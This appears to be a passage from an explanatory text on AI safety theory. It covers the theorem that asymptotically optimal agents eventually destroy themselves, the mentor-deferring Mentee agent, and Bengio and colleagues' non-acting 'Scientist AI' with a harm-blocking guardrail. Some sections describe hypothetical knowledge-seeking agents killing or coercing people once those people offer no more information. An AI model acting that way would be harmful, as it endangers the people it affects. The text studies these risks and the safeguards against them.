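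If the lever stays available, the agent does better to learn the other R bits first. It then has no other information to lose, so it pulls the lever even if it is 99 per cent sure of the trap. Under the four conditions of the earlier proof, the highest information value of any policy goes to zero, so the agent eventually learns what a lever that remains available does, either from other evidence or by pulling it. KL-KSA learns to predict the results of actions it has not taken partly because it tests whatever it can't find out more safely.

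### Why asymptotically optimal agents try everything

Once KL-KSA has learned what the lever does, it has no reason to pull it again. BayesExp and Inq explore as KL-KSA does, but to gain reward. They are asymptotically optimal, and no finite number of tests is enough for such agents. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that, under an assumption about the real world, asymptotically optimal agents are eventually destroyed or incapacitated with probability one.

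The "No Heaven" assumption is that the value of the agent's policy in the real world does not keep coming arbitrarily close to 1, the value of receiving the maximum reward forever. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as such rewards don't fill nearly all of its effective horizon.

The theorem also needs a definition of what an agent is able to bring about. An event is accessible infinitely often if there are

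- a computable plan of some fixed length,
- a situation that a program can recognise and that keeps recurring, and
- a probability ε above zero,

such that carrying out the plan from that situation causes the event with probability at least ε. For a strongly asymptotically optimal agent in a world without heaven, every event either happens or stops being accessible in this sense, with probability one.

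The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an asymptotically optimal agent pulls a lever 50 times and then never again, although the lever remains within reach. There is a computable world that matches the real one through the first 50 pulls and gives the maximum reward forever after a 51st. Because the agent never makes that pull, it receives the same percepts and acts the same way in both worlds. In the second world, it is always one pull away from a value of 1, but by the No Heaven assumption its actual value stays below 1 by some margin. This gap never vanishes, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal, which contradicts the assumption.

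The same argument applies to plans of several steps. If the agent carries out the first nine steps of a ten-step plan infinitely often, it is one action away from an imaginary heaven infinitely often, so it must also complete the plan infinitely often. If each completion destroys the agent with probability 0.01, its chance of surviving is 37 per cent after 100 completions, 0.004 per cent after 1,000, and zero over an infinite life.

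An agent that is only weakly asymptotically optimal has a little more freedom, because the theorem then covers only opportunities that make up a lasting share of all time steps. If the lever is within reach only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the agent may ignore it forever, because the lapses become too rare to affect its long-run average.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter deliberately leave destruction undefined, since the theorem holds for any event. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that percepts no longer depend on the agent's actions. They call the agent incapacitated if its own destruction becomes inaccessible. The term fits a person or an autopilot, because either would have to lose a great deal of ordinary capacity before it had no means of destroying itself. For people, they observe, mental hospitals know that even a pen is such a means. The term would be odd for a chess program,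 which never had any.

Researchers already knew that agents with sublinear regret in recoverable worlds fall into traps in worlds that have them. It is more surprising that asymptotically optimal agents do too, because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement that doesn't count past mistakes against the agent.

The theorem does not apply to AIXI, because AIXI can stop trying an action for good. In an example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other either gives 0 for ever, with a prior probability of one half, or gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. With a discount of 0.9, trying the second action at the first step is worth 0.5875, more than the 0.5 from never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and receives 0, the probability that it will always give 0 rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so a Bayesian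 agent never tries it again. Earlier sections treated this as a defect of AIXI, but Cohen, Catt and Hutter say it seems reasonable in view of their theorem. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, though it bothered him that he might be missing out all the time.

### Deferring to a mentor

Their alternative is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. At each step, Mentee either takes the action with the highest expected reward, as AIXI does, or lets the mentor choose. The mentor need not be an expert at collecting reward, but somebody has to trust the mentor not to cause a disaster while exploring.

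Mentee starts with a prior over possible worlds and another over the policies the mentor might be following, both with finite entropy and both including the truth. It defers with probability

β = Σ 1/(m²(m + 1)) · min{1, (η/m) × expected information gain}

summed over every number of steps m and every starting point from 0 to m − 1 steps ago. The information gain is what Mentee expected, at that starting point, to learn from m steps under the mentor's control. The formula closely resembles Inq's. Inq, however, considers the most informative plan it can find, while Mentee considers what the mentor is likely to do, and it counts information about the mentor's policy as well as about the world.

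Requests for help become rarer as the agent learns, because it expects less information from each new trial. For example, if an action gives a reward with an unknown probability, and all probabilities are equally likely at first, the first trial provides an expected 0.28 bits of information. After five rewards and five failures, the next trial provides an expected 0.058 bits, and after fifty of each, 0.007 bits.

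For an agent with a bounded horizon, Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that, with probability one, the chance of deferring goes to zero and the value of Mentee's policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, up to a vanishing error. The proof is the same as for Inq, with the mentor replacing the information-seeking policy. When the mentor has little left to teach, Mentee's forecasts of the mentor's results are nearly right, so it would detect if it were collecting less reward than the mentor would. An agent that always deferred would trivially match its mentor, but it would take up the mentor's time forever and could never do better.

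The paper acknowledges that the guarantee covers only the safety of Mentee's exploration. Mentee's forecasts may generalise badly, and it may then destroy itself while pursuing reward. The second result would still hold, because it compares Mentee with what the mentor could achieve from Mentee's present position, and inside a trap the mentor would do no better. The paper also discusses a stricter design by Kosoy, in which the agent takes an action in a given state only if it has seen the mentor take it there. That rule requires a world with finitely many states, because otherwise the agent may never see the same state twice.

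The experiment again used Aslanides's browser programs. Cohen, Catt and Hutter compared Mentee with Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling on a 10 × 10 grid, with reward dispensers at least five moves from the start. Each dispenser gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell held a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that stepped into one received −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Every agent planned six steps ahead, and the results were averaged over 20 simulations.

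Mentee collected more reward than the other three agents and more than its mentor, while deferring on about 7 per cent of its steps. The others explored until they fell into traps. This illustrates the theorem well, but the mentor knew exactly where the traps were, which gave Mentee help that the other agents lacked. The comparison also omitted plain AIXI. Under the agents' prior, an unknown cell was as likely to hold a trap as a dispenser, and a trap took away 30 reward per step, while a dispenser gave 0.75 on average. AIXI would therefore have had good reason to stay where it was, safe but without reward. Including it would have shown how much of Mentee's success came from finding dispensers rather than just avoiding traps.

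### Whether a weaker standard escapes the theorem

Cohen announced the work in a forum post, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, where he advised against letting agents explore at all if a person or another trusted entity can do it for them. One commenter asked why he didn't conclude that Bayes-optimal agents such as AIXI are preferable. Cohen replied that Bayes-optimality barely constrains how much an agent explores, because almost every policy is Bayes-optimal under some universal prior. A Bayesian agent need not try everything, and it probably balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but nothing ensures that the balance is right, so it would also benefit from a mentor.

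Another commenter objected that the theorem concerns agents that must do well even if the laws of physics change tomorrow, and that people who are confident the laws won't change can skip most of that exploration. Cohen granted the point about physics but answered that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between forgoing knowledge and risking destruction. He compared the safe choice to slowing down science in certain areas. The objection does limit the theorem's reach, because the proof relies on worlds in which the 51st pull of a lever brings endless reward for no reason. If a designer excludes those worlds, the agent is no longer guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in all computable worlds, but it also no longer has to keep pulling the lever. It still faces the ordinary risk that an untested action is dangerous.

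A third commenter asked for a guarantee weaker than asymptotic optimality that would not reduce to maximising expected utility. Cohen said there was no really good answer and pointed only to a theorem in the paper, apparently the comparison with a mentor. The commenter then suggested judging an agent against the best policy in a restricted class, such as policies with short descriptions, so that no competitor could contain the ideal solution. He acknowledged that the obvious classes, such as all fast algorithms, include policies that make the right choice by luck. A tiny class can have the same problem. If an agent faces two unmarked doors, one of which leads into a trap, "go left" and "go right" are both very short policies, and one of them succeeds completely. No learner can match the successful policy in both possible worlds, because it has to choose a door before it knows which one leads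 to the trap.

*ASI Safety via AIXI*, a talk Hutter lists under November 2024, adds another remedy. According to the transcript in *Principled discussion of ASI safety by Marcus Hutter*, a pessimistic agent judges its actions by their worst-case results and leaves risky decisions to a mentor. In front of the doors, such an agent would ask for help. Pessimism could also reduce the danger that Mentee faces when it pursues reward on its own. How well it works depends on which worlds the agent considers plausible enough to include when it works out the worst case.

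### People as sources of information

The event in Cohen, Catt and Hutter's theorem can be the death of a particular person as well as the agent's own destruction, provided the death appears in the agent's history. In a world without heaven, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent that keeps finding opportunities to kill that person will eventually do so, even without hostility, because it tries every plan.

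The theorem doesn't apply to KL-KSA, but KL-KSA's objective doesn't include people's welfare. A person's death affects that objective only through the information it yields and the information it makes unavailable. If the agent can already predict everything a person would do, it loses no information when that person dies.

Some people expect curiosity to protect humans. Schmidhuber has argued in interviews that curious machines will have a reason to preserve life as long as they don't fully understand it. In 2023, the year he founded the AI company xAI, Elon Musk similarly argued that an AI that tries to understand the universe is unlikely to wipe out humans, because they are an interesting part of it.

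The theory of knowledge-seeking partly supports this. Suppose an agent could learn 20 bits by observing a person and 50 bits from an experiment that kills that person. With an endless, undiscounted horizon, it observes the person first and then runs the experiment, learning all 70 bits. Killing the person early would close off a source of knowledge, just as a trap does. But the protection ends once the agent has made its observations, as Schmidhuber's own qualification allows. If the agent has time for only the observations or the experiment, it runs the experiment at once.

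Being interesting to an agent also does not protect people if something else interests it more. Yudkowsky's device, which encrypts a regular stream and then reveals the key, would give Schmidhuber's agent more compression progress than people could, without needing any people. KL-KSA would eventually learn little more from the device, but it might still prefer a table of unknown digits to human company. People's memories hold a vast number of facts, but KL-KSA values every bit of information equally, so it would value those facts no more than equally informative entries in a telephone directory. Reading out the memories would serve its purpose as well as letting the people live.

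Even an agent that kept people alive would have no reason to treat them well. It gains nothing from watching behaviour it can predict, so it has an incentive to put people into unfamiliar situations, including ones they would never agree to. It also does not need many people, because it learns most of what they have in common from the first few, much as the first tosses of the biased coin provide most of the information about its bias. The fact that people are interesting is therefore a reason to preserve only some of them, and only for some time. A designer who wants the agent to protect human welfare has to add a further value to the objective, and the agent is then no longer a pure knowledge-seeker.

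### Separating knowledge from action

These dangers arise because the agent acts on its own estimate of what would be informative. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that would form such estimates without acting on them. This "Scientist AI" consists of a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which answers questions with probabilities. Its training rewards good explanations of the data, not success at changing the world. Cohen also worked on Inq and Mentee.

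Bengio and colleagues argue that probabilistic predictions can be used to design experiments, so scientific discovery doesn't require a reinforcement-learning agent. Expected information gain suits this purpose because it depends only on the weights of the theories and what each theory predicts for the experiment. A program could score a list of proposed experiments and give it to scientists, who would decide which to run. Lindley originally used the measure this way. KL-KSA calculates the same quantity, but it also plans sequences of actions to maximize it and carries them out.

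A system that only answers questions can still influence the world, since a published election forecast may change the election. As safeguards, Bengio and colleagues suggest fixing the training objective independently of the system's interactions with the world, and having the system make predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect. They would also use the system as a guardrail for other AI agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and block the action if that probability exceeds a limit.

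Information gain doesn't account for harm, so the guardrail limits the probability of harm separately. Suppose one experiment would yield 50 bits with a 5 per cent chance of killing somebody, and another would yield 30 bits with a one in a million chance. An agent that ranked them by information alone would choose the first. A guardrail with a limit of one in ten thousand would allow only the second. However, somebody has to define harm and set the limit, and Orseau's agent was meant to do without that kind of outside instruction.

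Bengio and colleagues expect the system to become safer and more accurate with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computation brings the system closer to it. But even with unlimited computing power, Solomonoff's predictor has to rely on its prior for an experiment unlike any in its data. Bengio and colleagues want the system to track its uncertainty, which would let it flag such a case for people to decide. If all its plausible theories wrongly predict that the experiment is harmless, though, the guardrail will allow it, just as KL-KSA pulls a lever it wrongly predicts to be safe.
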